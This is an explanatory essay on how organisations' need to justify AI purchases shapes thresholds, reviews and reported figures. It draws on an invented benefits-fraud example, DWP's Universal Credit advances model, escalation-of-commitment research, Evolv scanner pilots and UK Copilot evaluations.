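# How the need to justify an AI system shapes the use of its outputs

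## From a model's output to a decision

Organisations use AI systems to sort large numbers of cases. An insurer may use one to pick out claims to query, a benefits agency to find applicants who might be lying, and a police force to search a database for faces that resemble a suspect's. The system produces only a score, a match, an alert or a recommendation. Whether a payment then arrives late or an officer knocks on a door depends on choices people make, such as how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. The organisation making those choices usually has a stake in the outcome, because it has paid for the system or promised results from it, and needs it to look worth the money.

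The deployer is the organisation that uses a system, and the vendor is the company that sells it. An AI lab that uses its own model is both.

### Scoring 10,000 claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system to look for fraud. In one month it receives 10,000 claims, and 200 of them are fraudulent, though the agency doesn't know this. The 2% rate is invented but plausible. In a written answer to an MP, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the British government put benefit fraud at 2.2% of benefit spending, rather than of claims.

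The vendor trained its model on old claims and the agency's decisions on them. For each new claim, the model outputs a score from 0 to 100, which is higher the more closely the claim resembles past frauds. The score alone doesn't determine what happens to the claim, so the agency has to choose a threshold, the score at which an output triggers a further step. It picks 70. Claims below 70 go straight to payment. Claims at 70 or above go to human review, where a staff member reads the file, may ask for a payslip or a tenancy agreement, and then pays or refuses the claim. At the end of the month, someone adds up the refusals and sends the total to management.

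Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar system to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is money that new claimants can borrow to live on until their first regular payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's entry in the government's register of algorithms, the model outputs the probability that an advance is fraudulent, and a member of staff decides on every request it marks as high-risk.

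In the invented agency, a threshold of 70 might sort the month's claims like this:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 or above (flagged) | 140 true positives | 360 false positives | 500 |
| Score below 70 (not flagged) | 60 false negatives | 9,440 true negatives | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case that the system flags wrongly, which here means an honest claim. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (140 ÷ 500, or 28%). Recall is the share of all frauds that the system catches (140 ÷ 200, or 70%).

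The model's precision is only 28% because fraud is rare, not because the model is bad. It wrongly flags just 3.7% of honest claims, but there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so most of its flags fall on honest claims. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. The model is right about 9,580 claims in 10,000, or 95.8%, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of claims. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, makes the same point with spam in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). If 90% of an inbox is spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless.

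So a vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 96% accurate, or as 14 times better than picking claims at random (28% against 2%). A claimants' charity could just as truthfully call it wrong about seven in ten of the people it flags. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the department's own model, reports that it was 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent advances than a random sample. Readers cannot work out the model's precision from this ratio without knowing how common fraud is among the requests. If 2% of requests are fraudulent, the precision is about 6%; if 20% are, it is 58%.

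### Who pays for a mistake

The invented system's errors affect the people involved in different ways. The vendor has its fee and, unless the contract provides otherwise, loses nothing when the model is wrong. The buyer is the manager who put forward the business case, the written forecast of costs and benefits on which the agency approved the purchase, and could lose their reputation and perhaps some of their budget. The operator runs the system from day to day and has to find staff for 500 reviews. The reviewer can wrongly approve a claim or wrongly refuse one, and the first mistake is more likely to be noticed. An auditor may later raise a fraudulent claim that was approved, but a wrongful refusal goes unnoticed if the claimant doesn't appeal.

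The claimant bears most of the harm from a false positive, and how severe it is depends on what the agency does with a flag. The agency could pay all 500 flagged claimants on time and check their files afterwards. It could withhold payment until the review is finished, or refuse at once and wait to see who appeals. The scores and the 28% precision are the same in every case, but the 360 honest people among those flagged fare very differently. A false negative costs public money, and no individual claimant notices it. The ICO advises organisations to decide which kind of error to avoid based on how severe its consequences are, but the people who choose the threshold are not the ones who bear those consequences.

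In DWP's case, applicants whom the model marked as high-risk and a reviewer then approved got their money a median of one day later than those who weren't reviewed, though the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The delays affected some groups more than others. The model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. It also referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. Reviewers refused referred applicants from both groups at about the same rate, so an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be checked needlessly. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, noted in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that people in the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and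 supply extra evidence.

### The figure that reaches management

Suppose the invented agency saves £600 for each claim it refuses, each review costs £40 in staff time, and the licence fee for the month is £100,000. If the reviewers get every case right, they refuse 140 claims and save £84,000. The 500 reviews cost £20,000, which brings the total cost to £120,000. The agency therefore loses £36,000 that month, even though the model is 14 times better than chance.

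Now suppose the reviewers also refuse a quarter of the honest claimants in front of them, 90 people. Refusals rise to 230 and recorded savings to £138,000, and the agency records a gain of £18,000 for the month. The agency can measure precision only by its reviewers' decisions, so their mistakes also raise the measured precision from 28% to 46%, and the system appears to have improved.

The real model's statistics also depend on reviewers' decisions, since DWP counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refuses payment. But DWP has a protection that the invented agency lacks. Its reviewers see no score and do not know that the model sent them the case, and DWP mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones. A reviewer who refused honest people too readily would do so in both groups, which would narrow the gap in refusal rates and make the model look worse.

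The recorded savings from this tool are small. The NAO estimated them at £4.4m since May 2022. In December 2025 the department's most senior official wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, that the model had directly saved less than £5m over three years, through about 7,000 refusals (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He added that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented a good deal more. It is not known whether the model's direct savings cover its cost. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the department did not answer that question, and that a spokesperson instead described the model as three times better at identifying fraud risk. Both figures can be true, but only the savings figure bears on whether the tool pays for itself.

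DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but this claim is harder to check. In a 2020 report, auditors estimated the fraud at roughly £100m to £150m over 18 months. The department's estimate was £20m to £85m for 2021–22, on a wider definition, and £0 to £60m for 2024–25. According to the NAO, the model has been in use since May 2022, after the estimate had already fallen to £20m–£85m, a range that overlaps with the latest one. (Trendall dates the launch to 2021, in which case the model could have contributed to the earlier fall.) Schofield told the committee that the department has no random checking programme to measure the true rate of fraud in advances, so there is little evidence to test the claim against.

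A larger DWP programme, Targeted Case Review, could be reported as ahead of plan or behind it, depending on the figure chosen. Its staff check existing Universal Credit claims that are at risk of being wrong. The programme saved an estimated £581m over three years, 11% more than the department expected, according to NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). But in 2024–25, only 20% of the claims that staff reviewed were incorrect, which was below expectation. The department is now testing an AI model to choose which claims to review, with staff still making all the decisions, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November.

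### Justification pressure

The manager in the invented agency faces a £36,000 loss on a system that, according to the business case, would save money. The manager can report the loss, but the agency has other options that don't require changing the model. It could count all 500 flags as "fraud prevented", which at £600 each comes to £300,000. It could also move the threshold, hold payments for longer in the hope that some claimants give up, or hint to reviewers that they are approving too many cases. These options are attractive because of justification pressure, which is the need of a deployer, or of the people responsible for a system, to show that the system was worth its cost.

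Good evidence would relieve some of the pressure to justify an AI system, but often nobody has it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes decision-makers who have to justify deploying AI even though existing evaluations focus on what models can do and give them little idea of whether a system will produce real value or only move work elsewhere. These decision-makers then have to make their case with whatever numbers the system generates.

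Wanting to cut costs and needing to justify an AI system can look the same from outside, because refusing more claims serves both. They lead to different decisions when the system loses money. An agency that cared only about its budget would cancel the licence, while a manager under pressure to justify the system has a reason to keep it and look for a more favourable figure.

Taxpayers and shareholders are entitled to ask what a system returned for the money spent on it, and "less than it cost" is a legitimate answer. MPs received Schofield's figure of under £5m even though it was unflattering. Accountability turns into justification pressure when the person answering cannot risk giving one of the possible answers.

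When a human check fails, people most often attribute it to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The effect can be very large. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

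In other settings, people have not always deferred to AI outputs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), ran three experiments on advice in public-sector decisions, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence of automation bias. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), studied transcripts of real discussions among caseworkers and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Deference seems to depend a good deal on the task and on how the organisation presents the output, so a deployer whose reviewers agree with the system cannot simply attribute this to human nature.

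People can also show automation bias without any motive to favor the system. The radiologists had not bought it and gained nothing if it looked good. Justification pressure acts mostly on the people who set thresholds, write instructions for reviewers and choose what to count. It can change what happens to a claimant even if every reviewer thinks independently. The two can combine, as when a manager who needs more refusals puts the score in large type at the top of the file.

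Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If managers must raise the number of frauds found, they can loosen the definition of "found", which raises the number without changing the amount of fraud.

This section examines the claim that two deployers could run the same model, with the same accuracy, and use its outputs differently because someone at one of them has to show that the system is worthwhile. The question is a practical one. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the threshold on a facial recognition system to reduce its bias, then reversed the change the following month after forces complained that the system was producing fewer leads.

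## Why organisations need a system to look worthwhile

The manager of the invented benefits agency could end the loss of £36,000 a month by cancelling the licence, but many people in that position carry on. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put in. Psychologists trace it to how people feel about money they have spent and choices they have made. Some economists think carrying on may be in the manager's own interest, even though it harms the organisation. Budgets and contracts also add pressure to continue, regardless of how the manager feels.

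### Sunk costs and self-justification

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover, so in standard economics it should not influence later choices. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that it often does. They randomly assigned buyers of a university theatre's season tickets to pay the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each on average, while each discounted group used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The experiment had only 54 people, and the early difference just reached significance on a one-sided test. This is modest evidence that past payments influence behaviour, and it suggests that the effect fades after about six months.

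Their questionnaires produced much larger effects. In one, students imagined running a company that had spent 90% of a $10m research budget on a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% to finish the plane. In another group, told that nothing had yet been invested, only 10 of 60 favoured spending $1m on the same idea. Arkes and Blumer attributed the effect to people's wish not to appear wasteful. In another questionnaire, about a third of students chose the more expensive of two ski trips they had already paid for, even though they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, and students who had taken economics courses were about as likely to do so.

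The psychologist Barry Staw had earlier studied the people who make spending decisions. In his 1976 experiment, business students played a finance chief whose company could give an extra $10m to only one of two product lines. Some chose the line themselves, and others learned that someone else had chosen it. Five years later in the scenario, the chosen line had done either well or badly, and participants had a further $20m to divide between the two. They gave far more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest again to prove to themselves and others that their first decision was sound.

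Attempts to repeat Staw's result have often failed. Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the condition in which Staw had found escalation, where participants were responsible for the first choice and the news was bad, and found none. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), ran the full design in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Their participants gave more to whichever line was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan registered in advance, repeated Staw's study and two other influential ones. It found partial support for Staw.

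Staw had asked the responsible participants to justify their first choice briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left that step out of the Polish study, partly because writing a justification could also improve people's memory of the facts. The omission may matter for organisations, because a manager who has written a business case is much closer to Staw's participants. The failed replication is therefore weaker evidence about such managers than about people who simply made a choice, though the missing step may not be why it failed.

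The sunk cost effect has better support, but its size depends on the method. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a clearly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them, explained only about a third of this. But Białek and colleagues also describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in actual decisions. The figure of 41 students in 48 is probably a poor guide to what managers do with real budgets.

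### Why IT projects may be worse

Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, pooled 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect overall, with a stronger effect in experiments about information technology than in those about other projects. Frank and Jung (2018), in *Why IT-Projects Fail*, also found a significant overall effect of escalation in information systems research, but they put little trust in a single figure because a test showed that the underlying studies differed too much.

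The difference may arise because progress in software is hard to see. Programmers' estimates of how much they have finished tend to climb steadily to 90% and then stall, so a project can be "90% complete" for half its life. An AI system already in use can likewise seem nearly finished, because the vendor can say that the next version will fix the errors.

For evidence from outside the laboratory, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed American auditors of information systems. They defined escalation as a troubled project that kept receiving resources although the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. They asked about its frequency in three ways, and took the answers of the 361 auditors with the most relevant experience:

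| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| How many of your last five projects escalated? | 1.92, or 38% |
| What share of all the projects in your career escalated? | 30% |
| What share of all information systems projects escalate? | 38% |

This survey is the source of the often repeated claim that 30 to 40% of information systems projects show some escalation. The three answers agree closely, but the same auditors gave all three, relying on their own judgement of which projects deserved to continue. Only 26% of the auditors who received the survey returned it, and the data date from the 1990s, long before organisations bought today's AI systems.

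Escalated projects continued for an average of 21 months after the point at which the auditor would have intervened. Auditors rated only 23% of them as completed and successful, against 84% of a comparison group. The gap is partly due to the study's design, because Keil and colleagues had asked for comparison projects that had gone smoothly. Still, nearly a quarter of the projects auditors had wanted to stop or redirect eventually succeeded.

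Keil and colleagues also tested which explanation best separated the escalated projects from the others. Self-justification, sunk cost and conflicts of interest all had some predictive value, but the best predictor was the completion effect, the pull of a goal that seems close. It correctly classified over 70% of the projects in each group. Auditors recognised this effect in managers who argued that they had come too far to quit. Self-justification is therefore one of several reasons that projects escalate.

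### When carrying on is good for the manager

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut proposed in 1989 that a manager could escalate without making any error of reasoning. Their account, as Desai and Chulkov (2009), in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, summarise it, runs as follows:

1. A manager chooses a project. Superiors cannot observe directly how good the manager's judgement is, so they infer it from results.
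2. The manager runs the project and is often the first to learn that it is failing.
3. Stopping the project would tell everyone that the original choice was a mistake. The manager's reputation would suffer, and with it future pay and job prospects.
4. Carrying on keeps the information private for the time being.
5. If the manager's pay and prospects depend enough on reputation, the manager does better by continuing, even though the organisation does worse.

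A simple example, much cruder than the economists' model, shows how strong this incentive can be. Admitting the failure today would do some amount of damage, *L*, to the career of the benefits agency's manager. If the manager says nothing, the failure may still come out later, with probability *p*, and the delay makes the damage 50% greater. The expected damage from staying silent is then 1.5*pL*, which is less than *L* whenever *p* is below two-thirds. By this calculation, which leaves out the agency's loss of £36,000 a month, a manager who sees a 50% chance of discovery should keep quiet.

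In a laboratory experiment that Keil and colleagues describe, Harrison and Harrell led some participants to believe that they alone knew how a project was likely to turn out, and that stopping it would damage their reputation and career. These participants were more likely to continue with a doubtful project.

Observers may also reward persistence for its own sake. In the experiments in *Staying the course*, third parties entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated than to those who had pulled back. This trust had some basis, as the escalators later returned 15% more money. Similarly, in studies with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people were rated as more competent, warm and confident if they stuck with something they had already invested in. Without a prior investment, the pattern reversed. So a manager who cancels a system could lose standing both for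 the bad purchase and for giving up. But people in *Staying the course* were as likely to escalate in private as in public, which doesn't fit a purely strategic account. *Staying the course* suggests that people may have absorbed how others would judge them.

Continuing after bad news can also be right for the organisation. A system may improve, and running it for longer helps show whether it will. It may also prove useful for a purpose nobody had planned. Desai and Chulkov argue that managers who ignore these possibilities will abandon some projects too early, and they doubt that irrational error could account for as many as 40% of projects. In the benefits agency, a three-month extension to test a retrained model might be a sensible way to learn whether it works better. The same extension would be escalation if nobody had said what result would lead the agency to cancel.

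Pay, as well as reputation, can give a manager a reason to continue a project. Desai and Chulkov point out that paying a manager solely on a project's performance creates an incentive to hide bad news and put off stopping. They therefore favour basing pay on how managers reached a decision as well as on how it turned out. This would make it safer to report that a reasonable purchase had failed. Experimental support is weak. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed attempt in 2021 to reproduce the effects on escalation of holding people accountable for their decision process or for the outcome. The researchers followed the original materials as closely as they could, then tried again with stronger accountability.

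### What happens when someone new takes over

If self-justification keeps a failing system going, replacing the manager should help, because the successor has no earlier decision to defend. Replacing the manager should also help if the motive is to protect a reputation, because cancelling the system then reflects on the predecessor's judgement, and the successor may even gain by finding the problem. So when a project ends soon after a change of manager, the organisation cannot tell which explanation is right.

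A better test would keep the same manager but change who can see the results. Suppose the agency's finance department publishes the system's monthly losses. If the reputation account is right, the manager loses most of the reason to continue, because there is no longer a secret to protect. If the self-justification account is right, the manager still has a decision to defend and may defend it harder because others are watching.

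Other explanations predict that a successor may also carry on with the project. Prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk, holds that people facing a certain loss will gamble to avoid it. A successor who sees that £1m has already been spent can view cancellation as a certain loss, just as the buyer did, without being responsible for the purchase. Favouring the project may also matter more than being responsible for it. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which responsible people persisted because they favoured the chosen option more strongly. People who favoured it without being responsible reinvested about as much. This suggests that little will change if an agency replaces the buyer with someone else who strongly favours the system.

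The evidence is mixed on whether removing personal responsibility reduces escalation. *Vicarious entrapment*, a paper on escalation by people who did not make the first decision, cites three earlier studies in which it did, including Staw's. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) used a task modelled on poker, with real incentives, and found that responsibility, a preference for the earlier decision and framing the choice as a loss each led people to keep investing. But FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, the atlas entry for Staw's study, lists a mixed result for 2022 experiments by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt that tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. Replacing the person in charge may therefore help, but not reliably.

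### Promises, dates and contracts

A new manager also inherits the organisation's promises. Staw and Ross argued that people become committed to a decision when it is explicit, freely chosen, visible to others and hard to reverse. A business case that a manager has signed and sent to the board meets most of these conditions.

The promise becomes harder to abandon once other people rely on it. If the benefits agency's business case forecasts savings of £1m a year, the finance department may take £1m out of next year's budget before the system has saved anything. Someone then has to find the £1m, and admitting that the system loses money means asking for it back. A listed company that tells investors AI will cut its costs is in a similar position, because analysts will ask about the savings each time it reports results.

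The manager needs a favourable figure by the day the licence runs out and must be renewed, but some of the unfavourable evidence arrives after that. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses a claim in the eleventh month of a one-year contract and loses the appeal four months later. The agency counts the refusal as a saving when it decides whether to renew, and the reversal comes too late to affect the decision.

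The contract with the vendor determines who gains from the system's outputs. The invented agency pays a flat fee of £100,000 a month. It could instead sign a savings-share contract, which would pay the vendor, say, 40% of the money the agency saves. It could also have the vendor bear the risk. The agency would otherwise expect to pay £6m a month on 10,000 claims of £600, so it might give the vendor £5.95m a month to handle them all. The vendor would pay the approved claims and the reviewers, and keep what is left.

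The table compares the month in which reviewers refuse only the 140 fraudulent claims they see with the month in which they also refuse 90 honest claimants. The vendor's figures leave out its costs of building and running the model.

| Contract | Agency, no mistakes | Agency, 90 wrongful refusals | Vendor, no mistakes | Vendor, 90 wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | −£36,000 | +£18,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
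| Savings share (40%) | +£30,400 | +£62,800 | £33,600 | £55,200 |
| Vendor bears the risk | +£50,000 | +£50,000 | £14,000 | £68,000 |

Each wrongful refusal takes £600 from an honest claimant, and the contract determines who gets it. Under the flat fee, the agency gets all of it. Under the savings share, the agency gets £360 and the vendor £240. When the vendor bears the risk, it gets all £600.

The need to justify the purchase also depends on the contract. It is greatest under the flat fee, because the agency has paid £100,000 and must find savings to offset it, while the vendor has little direct interest in the number of refusals until the licence is due for renewal. Under the savings share, the agency recovers the cost of its reviewers after 56 refusals, so the manager will almost certainly have a gain to report. The vendor earns more with every refusal, which gives it a financial motive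 to encourage them even if nobody needs the system to look good. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays companies a share of savings in its WISeR pilot, and EviCore, which reviews treatment requests for private insurers, has contracts under which it bears some of the risk.

A buyer can weaken these incentives. The agency could withhold payment to the vendor for any refusal overturned on appeal, and stop counting those refusals as savings. This works only for claimants who appeal. If 10 of the 90 appeal and win, the other 80 refusals still count as savings, worth £48,000 to the agency and the vendor together.

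### From funding decisions to outputs

Most of this research examines whether people will keep paying for a project. The students with the plane, the finance chiefs dividing $20m and the managers in the auditors' survey all had to decide whether to continue. An agency that keeps a bad system for another year wastes money, but it might still treat every flagged claimant fairly. Researchers need evidence about thresholds, reviews and refusals to show that the need to justify a system changes how people use its outputs.

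The closest experimental link concerns how people read information about a project they are responsible for. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) studied how people search for information separately from how they evaluate it. In two of the experiments, people responsible for a failing decision were no more selective than others in looking for good news. But responsible people evaluated the information they found with a bias towards reinvesting. In their analysis, this bias explained part of the effect of responsibility on escalation. Arkes and Blumer found something similar when they asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41% among students who had already invested and 34% among those who had not.

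A manager who reads evidence this way might take a rise in refusals as a sign that the model is finding more fraud, when the reviewers have simply become harsher. The wish to defend a purchase could then affect how claimants are treated. This is an inference, because the participants in these experiments were judging whether to invest. They did not choose the score at which a claimant's payment would stop or tell reviewers what to do with a flag.

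## Pilots and purchase evaluations

The forecast in a business case usually comes from the vendor's figures or from a pilot, a small trial run before a purchase. If the forecast is too high, the manager has to explain a shortfall from the first month onward. Forecasts tend to be too high even when everyone involved is honest, because organisations buy the systems that look best.

### The best-looking bid

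Suppose five vendors offer the benefits agency a fraud model, and each model would bring a benefit of 10, in whatever units the agency uses. The agency doesn't know this, so it tests each model. Its estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The agency picks the model with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of five such estimates is about 15.8, so the agency signs a contract expecting a benefit of about 15.8 and gets 10.

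*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates introduces a bias, because a bid is more likely to win if its error happened to be in its favour. The bias grows with the number of bids, and the winning estimate averages 12.8 with two bids and 17.7 with ten. If each system costs 12, none is worth buying, but with five bids there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear to pay for itself.

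The disappointment is smaller when the bids differ more in true value, because the best one is then more likely to win. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007, but this pattern held. They recommend treating each estimate as evidence that only partly changes what the buyer already expected. If similar systems have delivered an average benefit of 10, and their true benefits vary as much as the agency's estimation errors do, an estimate of 16 should be lowered to 13. This adjustment requires a record of what earlier purchases delivered, which the buyer of a new kind of tool may not have, and a manager willing to lower the estimate for their own proposal.

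Choosing a measure of success after the pilot has the same effect as choosing the best-looking bid. Suppose a system has no effect on any of five unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant effect by luck. The chance that at least one will is 23%, and an agency that didn't choose its measure in advance can report whichever one does.

### Weapon scanners in New York

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless belongings. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against the company over claims that buyers had relied on. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, and had misled customers by claiming the scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was then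 used to stab a student. After officials raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms or scans (the agency's summary doesn't specify which) were false.

These were allegations, and the case led to a proposed settlement rather than court findings. It would let certain schools cancel their contracts, which generally locked customers in for several years. Without that option, a school that had believed the advertising could have discovered the false alarms with years of payments left. Not every customer wanted to leave. Cera and Koppelman, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, quote a school safety director who said he had confiscated several firearms on his first day with the scanners and hoped to buy more.

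New York City had its own evidence from a seven-month trial of the scanners in 2022 at Jacobi, a public hospital in the Bronx. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) published the results after a public records request. About 194,000 people walked through the scanners, setting off just over 50,000 alarms. About 85% of the alarms were false, and law enforcement officers, presumably carrying their service weapons, set off another 14%. Only 295 alarms, or 0.6%, involved anyone else with a gun, a knife or another possible weapon. In March 2024, the mayor announced plans to try scanners in the subway and said hospitals, among others, were telling him that the technology was meeting expectations.

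The subway pilot ran for 30 days that summer at 20 stations. Police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They gave the false positive rate as 4.29%, which is how often a passenger's scan produced a false alarm. If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms, and officers responding to them would have found no weapon 91% of the time.

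Neither figure shows how many weapons the scanners missed. Sommerfeldt reported in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that an investor in Evolv still praised the pilot for letting no guns through. The police figures include no check on people the scanner had cleared, so nobody can know whether that is true. Passengers could also decline the scan and use another turnstile, so anyone carrying a gun could easily avoid it.

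The city had not published a target for the pilot. When the mayor unveiled the scanners, he called them a "game-changer" and predicted that every turnstile would eventually detect guns, according to CBS News. In late August, after the pilot had ended but before its figures were published, he called it "very impressive". City & State's *The NYPD piloted weapon scanners in subways two months ago* (2024) reported in October that the police were withholding the results, and hours later the police released four sentences of them. Sommerfeldt found that neither the mayor nor the police would say what the pilot had been meant to show or whether it had succeeded. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants, called the results "objectively a failure". The police said that month that they had signed no contract with Evolv, so the mayor had no purchase to defend, though he did have a public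 prediction.

The investor also pointed out that the pilot had cost taxpayers nothing. Free pilots are one way for a city to start using AI without the scrutiny that a large purchase attracts. Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that AI often arrived outside the conventional procurement process. Formal review usually starts with a contract above a certain price, so a cheap subscription, or an AI feature added to software the city already uses, may not trigger it. Without that review, nobody has to write down what the system is supposed to achieve. If the city later considers paying for the system, staff may already depend on it, and whoever introduced it has a reason to want a good result.

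New York City's Department of Investigation opened an inquiry into how the administration had vetted Evolv, whose executives included former police officials. Evolv's chief executive had told investors in March that subways were not a good place for its scanners.

### Minutes saved by Copilot

British officials published much more about their trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Two evaluations from 2025 covered the same product over the same three months but gave different impressions of its value.

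The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Towards the end of the experiment, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked them to choose a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day. They had no comparison group and could not establish how users spent the time they saved.

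Survey respondents were probably keener users than non-respondents. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot during the trial, whereas about 20% of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. On the extreme assumption that everyone who skipped the survey saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes. The average therefore depends heavily on what is assumed about non-respondents.

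The Department for Business and Trade took part in the cross-government trial and also studied its own 1,000 licence holders. About 70% had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relies mainly on 300 diaries in which users listed each task they did with Copilot in one week, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

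The department then corrected for work that Copilot had created. If users discarded the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

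Researchers also watched 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports more accurately and in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. But their data analysis was less accurate and took 25 minutes, compared with just under 21. With only two or three people in each group, one unusually quick worker could have produced either result. The department concluded that bias had little effect on the diaries, but the data analysis result is evidence against this, because diary writers had reported saving time on that task.

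| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey responses | 300 diaries covering one week |
| Comparison with non-users | None | Small interviews and observed tasks only |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day per user | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |
| Effect on productivity | Users said it improved | No robust evidence of improvement |

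The two sets of findings can both be true, because an official can save 26 minutes without producing more work. Some officials in the business department told interviewers that they had used the time saved for training or a lunchtime walk. Measuring productivity was not one of the department's main aims, and it collected little data on it, so its failure to find an improvement is weak evidence that there was none. The department warned against comparing its findings with those of other departments. The findings differ largely because one team asked people to sum up their days, while the other asked about individual tasks and subtracted wasted effort.

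The 26-minute figure was soon repeated without its qualifications. In a written statement published by UK Parliament (2025), the government described the trial as a landmark experiment with a robust methodology. Microsoft wrote that Copilot had saved users 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. The evaluators had also written in their summary that participants "saved" this time, and explained further down that the savings were self-reported.

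An organisation can easily come to treat a figure like this as a promised saving. With 1,000 staff, 26 minutes each comes to 433 hours a day, or the work of about 58 full-time employees. If the finance department cut 58 posts on that basis, it would be relying on time that staff may have spent on walks or never saved.

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to supply the missing comparison in a third evaluation, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), which compared survey responses from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users. The team chose its main tests before collecting data and adjusted for the number of tests, which guards against picking the best result afterwards. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

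That figure measures something different from the 26 minutes, though it sounds like a more careful version of it. It matches the average of the eight separate estimates, which range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. The eight estimates add up to more than two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved over an hour.

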